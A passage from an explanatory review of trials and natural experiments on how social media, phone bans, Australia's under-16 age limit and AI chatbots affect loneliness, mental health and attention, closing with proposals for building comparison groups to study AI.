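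These changes are small. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move a person from the middle of a group of 100 past about two others, and is about a fifth of the average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The effect may be larger for young women. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.11 SD, while the estimates for men and older women were less than half that. We would expect this if Instagram harms young women through social comparison. However, the team had not planned to compare these groups, and if researchers compare enough groups, they will usually find a large effect in one of them by chance.

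About a quarter of participants also let the researchers track their app use. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but only about 9 fewer minutes on their phones. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and used all of that time on other apps. So the trial measured what happens when people replace Facebook or Instagram with TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and other apps, and it could have found a small effect even if phones did a great deal of harm. The records also cast doubt on the 2018 finding that people used the freed time to see friends, because the researchers had relied then on what participants said they did.

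Allcott and colleagues used the same data to check the kind of surveys of teenagers and adults that had dominated the debate. They analysed their participants as a survey researcher would, by comparing heavy with light users and by following people over time. Both methods gave wrong answers, with errors in unpredictable directions, and sometimes suggested a benefit where the experiment found harm. This is a good reason to give one trial more weight than many surveys that agree with each other.

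The 2020 team also pooled seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week, and found an average improvement of 0.11 SD. Individual results ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 SD, and the highest came from one of the smallest trials, with 140 people. In a broader 2025 meta-analysis, Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues pooled around 30 trials of quitting or cutting down and found an average gain in well-being of less than 0.2 SD. Laura Lemahieu and colleagues pooled ten trials of complete abstinence the same year and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. Meta ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, but did not publish it.

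The disagreement between the meta-analyses is smaller than it sounds. If the true effect is only 0.05 to 0.1 SD, small trials will give scattered results, and the average will depend heavily on which trials the researchers include. The 2020 trial had more participants than all seven earlier trials combined, and it gives the best available estimate of what happens when one adult leaves Facebook for a few weeks.

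### Blocking the mobile internet

In 2025, Noah Castelo and colleagues published a trial that addressed the problem of people moving to other apps. They recruited 467 people in the United States and Canada and used an app to block all internet access on the participants' phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. Half had the block in the first two weeks and half in the next two, so the second group served as a comparison for the first.

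The effects were much larger than in the Facebook trials. Mental health and well-being each improved by roughly half a standard deviation, and performance on a test of sustained attention improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Castelo's team compared the gain in attention to undoing about ten years of ageing. Time on the phone fell from more than five hours a day to less than three. People said they spent more time meeting others, exercising and being outdoors, which partly accounted for their improved mood.

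An effect eight times as large as Facebook's is possible, since the participants gave up much more. Of all these experiments, this experiment comes closest to testing the smartphone itself. But the comparison group had no restriction while it waited, so expectations could have affected the results more than in the 2020 trial. Only about a quarter of participants kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days, which shows how hard people find it to go without mobile internet even after volunteering. The attention test provides some protection against wishful answers because it measured performance instead of asking participants whether they felt more focused, but it also showed the smallest of the three effects.

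Castelo's result is relevant to capture of attention, but a person can happily spend hours on a phone. A trial by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested whether people use social media more than they want to. They paid some of about 2,000 Android users to cut down for three weeks and gave some an app for setting limits on their own future use. The payments continued to reduce use for weeks after they stopped, which suggests habit. Many people also used the limits without being paid to, which suggests that they did not trust their own self-control. The Hamilton Project (2026), an economic policy group in Washington, reports the team's conclusion that self-control problems, made worse by habit, explain 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure combines the experimental results with an economic model, so it is less certain than the observed behaviour.

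### Giving people a chatbot

Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, with no comparison group that went without it. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to conversations about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. An early analysis suggested that voice chatbots eased loneliness more than text, at least for light users. In the revised analysis, neither the format nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

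However, participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had. This finding received a lot of attention, but it is a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment. Participants were randomly assigned a voice but chose how long to talk. As in a survey, something else could explain the link. For example, a flatmate moving out in the second week could make a participant both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day would not correct for that. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to assign it, for example by asking some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

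On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start. But the trial also had no group without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot helped or whether people would have felt better anyway.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include such a group. They asked 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants earned $110 for finishing, plus bonuses for doing the task on more days, and sent timestamped screenshots as proof. Compliance averaged 6.6 days a week, and 155 people finished.

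The Replika users and the people playing word games did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. After one week and after two, the Replika users wanted company and support more than the word-game players did, but this difference had disappeared by the end. If chatbots satisfied people's need for company, as people who fear displacement suppose, the Replika users' wish for company should have weakened.

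With about 78 people in each group, though, this trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 SD or larger, so it would probably have missed any effect the size of those found in the Facebook trials. It is good evidence that three weeks of Replika does not greatly change an average adult's social life, but only weak evidence about smaller effects.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, usually good ones. They suggest that the chatbot influences human relationships because people see a mind in it. But people who saw a mind in the word games also tended to report larger effects, so part of the pattern may come from people who rate everything highly.

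De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews several other trials that compared chatbots with different alternatives, including one of his own. People who talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each conversation, but the relief did not build up over the week. In a six-week study, college students who were given a chatbot designed for well-being reported better well-being than students without it. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot did, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person. A chatbot may therefore be better than no company but worse than texting with a stranger, in which case whether it does harm depends largely on which of these it replaces.

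### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, to study what happens when a chatbot behaves like a friend. They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to make it act in a certain way. By adding or subtracting different amounts of it, they made five versions of Llama, an open model from Meta. The warmest joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

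The trial involved 3,534 British adults. Of these, 2,028 talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the rest had only one conversation. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones.

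Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, since people with an addiction can crave what they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues see a mild form of this in their results. Sadness at parting grew over the month, though mostly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. Some of it may have been the ordinary sadness people feel when anything ends.

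The team also found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more over time while liking it less. That figure means little by itself. About 68% came to want the chatbot more and 41% came to like it less, so 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated. The comparison between versions is better evidence, because the team assigned them at random. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed both changes. For those who also discussed emotional topics, which is closer to how people use companion chatbots, it was one more in every 11.

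None of this detectably improved or damaged people's health. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health and 0.04 SD for social health. Unlike Guingrich and Graziano's trial, this one was large enough to rule out a difference in emotional health of much more than 0.05 SD. People who talked about their feelings for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD, than those who discussed politics. But the trial did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single one, so it cannot show whether a month of talking about feelings is harmful or just less beneficial than a month of talking about politics.

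Moderately warm versions were the most popular and created the most attachment. By the team's measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level of warmth. Users who rate single conversations already favour flattery, and they will also favour warmth because they give their ratings before the novelty has worn off.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

We can learn little from these trials about how most people use AI, which is to get things done. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. About 84% used it mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. In the summer of 2026, 306 people gave up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. The design closely follows the 2020 Facebook and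 Instagram trial.

| | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | AI assistants, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35,442 US users | 625 US users |
| Least daily use to take part | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Payment for each week away | $25 | $40 |
| Time away, main and comparison groups | six weeks and one week | 14 days and one day |
| How researchers checked | Meta's own records | a browser extension, the user's list of ChatGPT conversations, and questions |
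| Gap between the groups in finishing the last survey | about 2 percentage points | about 12 percentage points |

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more among people who gave up AI for two weeks than among the comparison group. They also saw people in person more often (by 0.18 SD) and felt more supported by others (by 0.10 SD). In daily reports, the gap between the groups in time spent socialising widened over the two weeks. The people who gave up AI did not work longer hours without it. Two weeks after the trial, they were still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 SD.

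The likely mechanism is that using AI for everyday tasks displaces small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe or working through an idea with a colleague. About 8% of the written comments from people who gave up AI mentioned asking others for help they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot, and 19% described seeking more contact in general. But 42% reported little or no change, so if this is the mechanism, it affects a minority.

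The main result calls for caution because, given the margin of error, the true effect on loneliness could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Zhao and colleagues had also planned a trial that could detect effects of 0.3 SD, and they found one a third of that size using a more sensitive analysis than the one they had registered, though the registered method, corrected for dropout, gave estimates of similar size.

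The dropouts matter because about 86% of people with $80 at stake completed the last survey, compared with 74% of the comparison group, who had less than $6 at stake. If the extra people who left the comparison group had become half an SD less lonely than those who stayed, their absence would create a false gap of about 0.07 SD in that survey, which is most of the effect. There is no sign that they had, but the researchers could adjust only for what they had measured.

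People's answers may also reflect what they expected to happen. Two weeks after the trial, those who had given up AI reported using it much less than the comparison group did (by 0.43 SD), but the ChatGPT records that about half the participants shared showed no significant difference. The findings could both be right, because the records leave out the other participants and other companies' chatbots. Still, this is the only result that researchers could check against behaviour, which they can't do for loneliness, and the records supported it only weakly.

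Heavy daily users also did not benefit more than light ones, although we would expect them to if AI use caused the loneliness. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of a person's routines over time, so removing it changes more of their day. This explanation is plausible, but another trial needs to test it.

Giving up AI did not significantly change people's mood or general well-being, whereas giving up Facebook did. But the AI trial had 625 people and would usually miss an improvement of 0.06 SD, the effect found for Facebook among nearly 18,000 people. The results therefore don't show that AI is easier on people's mood than Facebook. The AI trial did find an effect on loneliness, which the 2018 Facebook trial had not clearly found.

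Allcott and colleagues pooled seven social media trials. The first, in which people in Denmark went a week without Facebook, appeared in 2016, twelve years after Facebook began. The AI trial came sooner, four years after ChatGPT, partly because its designers could copy an existing method.

### When one person leaves and when everyone does

All of these trials change the life of one person at a time, while that person's friends carry on as before. For social media this is a serious limit, because the value of a network depends on who else is on it. Allcott and colleagues warn that the results could differ if many users left at once. The reasoning is easier to follow with three quantities:

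- *a* is what someone gains by stopping their own use.
- *m* is what they miss because their friends are still online, such as invitations and jokes.
- *c* is what they gain when their friends stop too, such as company from people who are no longer looking at a screen.

gain from leaving alone = *a* − *m*

gain when everyone leaves = *a* + *c*

A deactivation experiment measures only the effect of leaving while one's friends stay. Suppose the Facebook result of 0.06 SD combines a gain of 0.08 from leaving with a loss of 0.02 from missing out. If everyone left, nobody would miss out, and if having friends leave too added another 0.05, the total gain would be 0.13 SD, more than twice what the trial found. Twenge makes this point with the example of a teenager who puts down the phone and finds nobody at the mall.

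But *c* can also be negative. If a football team arranges its matches in a Facebook group, a teammate can text a player who leaves, but the matches may stop if everyone does. If *c* were −0.05, the gain when everyone leaves would be only 0.03 SD. The trial's result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what social media does to a community.

Leonardo Bursztyn of the University of Chicago and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept it, and the average was $59. When asked about a plan for everyone at the university to give it up together, students were willing to pay an average of $28 to make it happen. The answers for Instagram followed the same pattern. Many students seem to use these apps partly because they would miss out if only others did, and would prefer that nobody used them.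 The answers reflect what students think they would like, and students may be wrong about what would make them happier.

A chatbot's usefulness depends much less on who else uses it. ChatGPT explains a tax form equally well whether or not the user's friends have accounts, and people without accounts don't miss party invitations. For loneliness, *m* should be close to zero, so a trial that removes AI from one person should come closer to measuring what would happen if a whole town gave it up. The estimate of 0.10 SD from 625 people may therefore be more useful to lawmakers considering AI than the estimate of 0.06 SD from a far larger trial is to those considering Facebook, although the AI estimate is much less precise.

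The other term, *c*, remains because each conversation involves two people. If a participant calls their father for a recipe instead of asking a chatbot, the father also gets a call, but he isn't in the trial, so nobody measures his loneliness. If everyone gave up AI, participants would receive such calls as well as make them. That would make the full effect larger than the measured one, if the calls were welcome.

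An employee who gives up AI alone may fall behind colleagues who still use it, which wouldn't happen if everyone gave it up. A pupil who gives it up alone may also fall behind if the teacher has come to expect essays as good as a chatbot's. Companion chatbots could affect even people who never use them, if enough of their possible partners stop looking for a relationship. These effects should grow as more people rely on AI, so trials on individuals may be more informative now than in ten years.

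Besides not capturing network effects, the large trials enrolled no children, whom most of the new laws are meant to protect, and none lasted longer than a few months. Researchers could measure *c* for social media by paying whole friendship groups or schools to leave together, but this is expensive and requires nearly everyone to agree. Most of the evidence on whole communities instead comes from places where a network arrived or a ban took effect without a researcher arranging it.

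## Natural experiments from network rollouts, school phone bans and age limits

When a whole college, school or country gains or loses a technology at once, researchers can measure effects that trials on individuals miss. But nobody has assigned a comparison group at random, so researchers have to find one.

### How difference-in-differences works

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose two colleges ask their students every spring whether they have recently felt depressed. Elm College gets Facebook in the autumn of 2004, and Oak College gets it later.

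| | Spring 2004 | Spring 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm (gets Facebook in between) | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
| Oak (still without it) | 26% | 28% | +2 points |

estimated effect = 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points

Elm's students were already happier than Oak's before Facebook arrived, so the lower rate of depression at Elm in 2005 doesn't show that Facebook helped. Looking only at Elm suggests an effect of 5 points, but 2 of those probably came from something that affected both colleges, such as a bad job market.

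The estimate depends on the parallel trends assumption, that Elm's figure would also have risen by 2 points without Facebook. Researchers can check whether this is plausible by looking at earlier years. If depression at Elm was already rising by 5 points a year before Facebook arrived, the extra 3 points can't be attributed to Facebook. The case is stronger when many colleges get Facebook at different times, because something else that raises depression would have to coincide with its arrival at each of them.

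### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges in stages before opening to the public in September 2006. Students needed an email address from a participating college to join. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin worked out when Facebook reached 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page. They combined those dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health between 2000 and 2008.

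Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job, and equivalent to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The effect grew with time on the platform over the two and a half years that the data cover.

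Facebook reached selective colleges first, and their students already had worse mental health. The method can account for a constant gap like this, but a widening one would bias the results. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that mental health at the earlier and later colleges had been diverging before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, which avoids comparing colleges.

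Two findings suggest that social comparison caused the harm. The effect was larger among students who might feel they compared badly with their peers, such as those who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. After Facebook arrived, students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs. This fits what people posted at the time, which included plenty of drinking at parties but little drug use. The researchers found no significant evidence that disruptive internet use caused the harm, which counts against the explanation that Facebook did harm mainly by capturing students' attention.

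The evidence that Facebook made students feel worse by leading them to compare themselves with others is good but indirect. But Facebook may also have made it easier to organise parties and leave people out of them. Students living off campus would then have felt worse partly because they missed more, not only because they saw more of what they missed.

The study's big advantage over the trials in which people left Facebook is that it measured what happens when nearly everyone in a community starts using a network together, since about 85% of students joined once they could. Its estimate of 0.085 SD is larger than the 0.060 SD that adults gained by leaving Facebook individually in 2020. We would expect a larger effect if a network does more harm to a group than to each person separately, but the studies also differed in their questions, age groups and versions of Facebook.

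Most of these students had Facebook before the iPhone existed, so the result concerns social media, not smartphones. Braghieri and colleagues also estimate that Facebook explains about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over the past two decades. That figure is much less certain because it depends on strong assumptions about how a measurement from the 2000s applies to later years.

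One of the best causal studies of social media came out in 2022, but the evidence for it had existed since 2008, when the last survey in its data took place.

### Broadband in Italy and Spain

Two European studies of fast internet also found harm. In 2022 Dante Donati and colleagues used Italian hospital records from 2001 to 2013. Towns near certain telephone exchanges could get fast internet earlier than towns further away, although the distance had never mattered for phone calls. Broadband access increased diagnoses of depression, anxiety and some other disorders among young people but not among older people. Diagnoses of eating and sleep disorders rose only among young women.

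Esther Arenas-Arroyo, Daniel Fernández-Kranz and Natalia Nollenberger studied the spread of fibre-optic broadband across Spanish provinces between 2007 and 2019. Where fibre spread, hospital cases of mental and behavioural disorders rose among adolescent girls but not among boys. Girls also slept less and spent less time with family and friends. This is some of the better evidence that time online displaces other activities.

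These studies measure the effect of a home internet connection, which brings games, pornography, streaming, gambling and dieting websites as well as social media, so they can't show which of these does the damage. A family with fibre may also watch more television late at night, and a girl would then lose sleep even if she had no Instagram account. Unlike questionnaires, hospital records don't depend on how people answer questions, but they include only serious cases among people who seek help. Donati's team found similar increases in emergency admissions and self-harm, so a greater willingness to see a doctor probably doesn't explain the Italian result.

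Together, the three rollout studies make it hard to attribute the link between internet use and poor mental health solely to unhappy people going online. They provide less evidence about the effects of removing the technology.

### Phones in locked pouches

The largest test of that comes from schools. As of 2026, about two-thirds of US states have laws limiting phones in schools. Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, studied a strict version, in which pupils keep their phones sealed in a magnetic pouch from arrival until they leave. Yondr, the main maker of these pouches, gave the researchers records of 4,607 public schools that had bought them. They compared changes at these schools with changes at similar schools that never bought pouches.

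Pupils mostly followed the rule. Teachers reported that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. Teachers who campaigned for the pouches might have overstated the drop, but phone location data also showed activity at the schools falling by about 30% by the third year. That figure understates the change among pupils, because it includes teachers' phones and phones that nobody is using.

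The benefits were harder to find:

- Average test scores hardly changed. The researchers could rule out an improvement of more than about 0.008 SD.
- High schools gained about 0.024 SD, mainly in maths, while middle schools lost about half that much.
- Attendance, pupils' own ratings of their attention in class and perceived online bullying did not measurably improve.
- Suspensions rose by about 16% in the first year, and then the increase faded.
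- Pupils' well-being fell by about 0.2 SD in the first year but was 0.16 SD above its starting point by the third.

The attention result is surprising, since improving attention is the main argument for these bans. Brian Jacob, one of the researchers, suspects that pupils switched to laptops or to "old fashioned" distractions such as passing notes and daydreaming (Ford School of Public Policy's *Lockable phone pouches in schools improve student well-being over time*, 2026).

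The comparison schools also had phone rules, and many told pupils to keep phones out of sight. Most schools that bought pouches had a fairly lenient rule before. The study therefore measures the benefit of moving from a lenient rule to a strict one, and moving from no rule to a strict one might bring a larger benefit.

The well-being results matter most for the debate about harm, but they are less certain than the test-score results. A rise of 0.16 SD would be nearly three times the gain from leaving Facebook in the 2020 trial. But only schools that adopted pouches early have reached a third year, and they may differ from later adopters. The researchers also measured well-being as an average for each school and used standard assumptions to convert the result into an effect per pupil, which adds uncertainty.

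The fall in the first year also shows how short studies can mislead, since a team that stopped after one year would have concluded that pouches make pupils unhappy. *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate* (Zaske, 2026) quotes Thomas Dee, another of the researchers, who calls schools' early experience "sobering" but expects benefits as they adjust. That hope is reasonable, but two more years of data would be better evidence.

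An earlier study of Florida seemed more favourable. In 2025 David Figlio and Umut Özek examined a large urban district that required pupils to keep phones silent and out of sight all day. The ban took effect in every school at once, so they compared schools where phone use had been high with schools where it had been low. Any effect of the ban should have been larger in the high-use schools. Suspensions rose at first, as they did with pouches, and by the second year test scores and attendance had improved.

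The improvement in scores was about 0.6 percentile points, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to between the 50th and 51st. The pouch study rules out an average gain of more than about 0.3 percentile points. The difference between these results is too small for a teacher to notice in a class, even though one ban could be reported as a success and the other as a failure. Elsewhere, bans seem to have raised scores in England, mostly among weaker pupils, but not in Sweden.

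### Australia's age limit

Australia's age limit reaches further than any school phone ban because it also applies at home. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The rule covers only accounts, so it still allows a 14-year-old to watch YouTube without logging in.

The regulator's own evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the rule took effect and again about three months afterwards. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Children used messaging apps and online games more often, but their well-being, offline activities and problems with internet use hardly changed.

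Most of the remaining accounts stayed open without any trickery. Half of the children who still had an account said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. Another 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older. Very few needed a VPN, which hides the country someone is in.

The regulator has an interest in showing that its rule works, but these results are hardly favorable, and Stanford's Social Media Lab helped design the evaluation. The lack of a comparison group is a more serious weakness. Children use social media more as they get older, and these children were some months older at the second survey, so their use might have risen without the rule. The rule may therefore have reduced use somewhat more than the results suggest.

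The other figures are harder to interpret. Howell (2026), in *Is Australian Social Media Age Gating Working?*, reports an earlier eSafety survey of 898 parents, who said that the share of their 8- to 15-year-olds with an account had fallen from just under half to 31.3%. But parents don't always know whether their children use social media, and in the later survey the share of parents who were unaware that their child had recently used it rose from 23% to 33%. Haidt and two colleagues emphasise that platforms removed 4.7 million accounts, according to Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*. That total can be consistent with only a ten-point fall in ownership, because some of those accounts were probably duplicates or long abandoned, and a child who loses an account can open another.

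*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) did have a comparison group. The study followed 408 adolescents and used regression discontinuity, which compares people just below a cut-off with people just above it. A boy of 15 years and 11 months is much like a boy of 16 years and one month, except that the rule applies only to the younger boy, so a sudden jump in social media use at 16 would be good evidence that the rule works.

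Barnes and colleagues found no clear jump, but their study was unlikely to detect one because only 87 participants were close enough to the cut-off for the main analysis of daily use. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, with a margin of error running from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, so the rule could have worked perfectly or backfired badly. The team had planned for a difference of 45 points, which would have required platforms to enforce the rule far more strictly than they did.

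The same data look different with the method from the start of this section. Daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds fell from 78% to 69%, while among those aged 16 or over it rose from 80% to 89%:

(69 − 78) − (89 − 80) = −18 percentage points

That would be a substantial effect, but half of it comes from the older group, where daily users rose from 80 out of 100 to 86 out of 97. An increase of six teenagers is a weak basis for a conclusion about a national law, and the researchers had not planned this comparison. The fall among 14- and 15-year-olds is a hint that the rule had some effect, and the larger follow-ups should show whether it did.

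Australia's age limit on social media doesn't seem to have driven children to chatbots so far, though some people feared it would. In every age group that Barnes and colleagues surveyed, more adolescents reported spending less time with AI companions than reported spending more. The eSafety survey found no significant change in the use of AI chatbots, as Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*. But most children kept using social media, so the limit freed up little of their time.

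The three-month results appear to be the latest from either team. Both planned another survey for the end of 2026.

### A rule that nobody followed and a rule that didn't help

Critics of Australia's law can point out that well-being did not improve, and supporters can answer that most children never left. The supporters are right that the data don't yet show whether leaving helps. A simple calculation explains why:

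average effect = share of children who stop × effect on each child who stops

*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of young users who stopped using restricted platforms because of Australia's age limit. About four months after the limit took effect, 63.8% of the Australian 14- and 15-year-olds surveyed had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of 16- to 18-year-olds. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms at the same rate as the older one, about 27% of those who would have used them had stopped because of the limit. Using American 14- and 15-year-olds as the comparison raises the estimate to 35%.

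Suppose stopping social media use improves a child's well-being by 0.06 SD, the gain for adults who left Facebook. If 27% stop, the average rises by 0.27 × 0.06 = 0.016 SD. A survey of 803 children can reliably detect only changes of roughly 0.1 SD or more, so eSafety would have found no improvement in well-being even if stopping helped every child who did it.

The pouches are a better test of whether a rule helps, because pupils obeyed it. Phone use in class fell by about four-fifths and test scores stayed flat, so phones in class were not lowering scores by much, at least compared with whatever pupils did instead. We can't yet draw a similar conclusion from Australia.

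Poor compliance still matters to a lawmaker, because a rule has to change what children do before it can help them. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that this one will without further measures. The teenagers they surveyed thought about 30% of people their age were complying, but said that on average 68% would have to comply before they would too. They also thought those who complied were less popular. If the popular teenagers stay on Instagram, the others have a reason to return. Those who had stopped using social media reported less pressure to check their phones and better time with family and friends, but also more boredom and more trouble keeping up with friends.

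Teenagers' stated thresholds may not predict what they would do. Bursztyn also runs a company that develops tools for limiting phone use, and Duckworth holds shares in it, so both could benefit if people conclude that bans alone don't work. Their compliance figures are nevertheless close to those from other surveys. Their prediction also assumes that platforms will keep enforcing the rule weakly. If half of the remaining account holders have never been asked their age, the regulator can still try to make platforms ask.

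### What natural experiments on AI have measured

Almost nothing comparable to the Facebook study exists for AI. Several events could have served as natural experiments, but researchers have mostly used them to study work and money. No one seems to have used them to compare loneliness, friendship or mental health between people who lost access to a chatbot and similar people who kept it.

The cleanest natural experiment was in Italy. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less routine work. The improvement among less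 experienced programmers is weak evidence of harm from cognitive offloading, but it may also reflect the large amount of bad advice that early versions of ChatGPT gave beginners. Another team, led by Jeremy Bertomeu, looked at share prices.

Nobody could have learned much about loneliness from Italy's ban anyway, because few people relied on ChatGPT so early. If 10% of Italians had used it regularly, and each had become 0.10 SD less lonely without it, as in the 2026 trial of giving up AI, the national average would have changed by only 0.01 SD. Some regular users also bypassed the block with a VPN.

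The best evidence on displacement comes from a comparison with countries where ChatGPT was never officially available. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by about 25% relative to similar Russian and Chinese websites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. People were evidently asking a chatbot what they used to ask other people. Participants in the 2026 trial described the same kind of small exchange. But Gordon Burtch and colleagues found no similar decline in programming communities on Reddit, and suggested that stronger social ties protected them.

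Service outages are attractive to researchers because they are frequent and unplanned. Qiang Cheng and colleagues found that investors traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down. An outage of a few hours can show that people depend on a chatbot for a task, but it is too short to change their friendships.

Companies have also changed or withdrawn chatbots that people were attached to. De Freitas and colleagues found that after Replika removed erotic role-play, many users mourned their companion as if someone else had taken its place. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth. After an outcry, it restored the model for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Studies of the protests rely on users' posts, and the users who post are likely to be the most attached.

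Even a careful study of these withdrawals would be easy to misread. Grief at losing a chatbot shows that someone was attached to it, but not whether they were better off with it. In the pouch study, pupils' well-being fell for a year before it rose. If former GPT-4o users were unhappy in March 2026, they might have lost a real source of support or been getting over a habit, and researchers would need to follow them for much longer to find out.

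Character.AI's change of policy is more promising. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds who had used the service heavily with 18-year-old heavy users, who kept their access. They would have to find enough heavy users of both ages, confirm that the 17-year-olds lost access, and check whether they had moved to another chatbot. No such comparison seems to have been published yet.

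### How to create a comparison group for AI

Natural experiments need a comparison group of people who lack the technology for reasons unrelated to their own lives. Facebook took two and a half years to expand from one college to the general public, and broadband spread only as engineers laid cables. ChatGPT became available in most of the world on the same day, to anyone with a browser. People who still don't use it have generally chosen not to, so they differ from those who do. The countries that lack it, such as China and Russia, differ from the rest in many other ways, and China now has excellent chatbots of its own.

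When everyone gets a technology at once, researchers can still use the Florida design and compare places where people use it a lot with places where they use it little. For example, schools where every pupil has a laptop and little supervision may have taken up chatbots faster than others. But such schools may have been changing in other ways too, so the result would be less convincing than one from a staggered release.

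Companies already stagger releases for technical or legal reasons, and they could also do so to help researchers. In the autumn of 2024 OpenAI brought a more natural voice mode to the European Union about a month after the United States, but a month is too short to learn much about friendship. If a company released a feature designed for companionship in randomly chosen regions six months before the rest, and gave outside researchers the dates, the researchers could study its effects much as Braghieri and colleagues studied Facebook's. The company would lose some revenue, and users in the late regions could switch to a rival, so this would work best for features that rivals don't have.

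Schools are a more practical place to start, because they often can't introduce a new tool everywhere at once. Estonia planned to begin its national school chatbot programme in 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in two year groups and add others later. A district that can train only a third of its teachers each year could draw lots to decide which schools go first. The schools that wait would be a fair comparison group, and the district would spend nothing extra on the tool itself. Before any school starts, the district would need to measure how pupils are doing, including their exam results and how often they ask each other for help.

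Someone also has to write down when each school's rules take effect. No official register shows when each American school restricted phones, so Allcott and colleagues depended on a manufacturer's sales records. Schools are now making rules about AI just as unsystematically, and researchers in 2035 will struggle to reconstruct them from old newsletters.

Age limits will create further cut-offs. The UK government has announced a minimum age of 18 for romantic AI chatbots, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK Government announcing a ban on social media*. In Australia, codes that took effect in March 2026 require AI chatbots to check users' ages, according to *Banned, Delayed, or Just Broken?* by the Consumer Choice Center, which campaigns against such rules. Evaluating these limits would take far more people than the *BMJ* study, in which Barnes and colleagues had 49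 and 38 on the two sides of the cut-off. If about 80% of people just above a cut-off used a service daily, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take at least 1,000 people on each side. Fewer teenagers use romantic chatbots than Instagram, so researchers would probably have to recruit many thousands and begin before the rule takes effect.

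## Individual cases, company documents and trials

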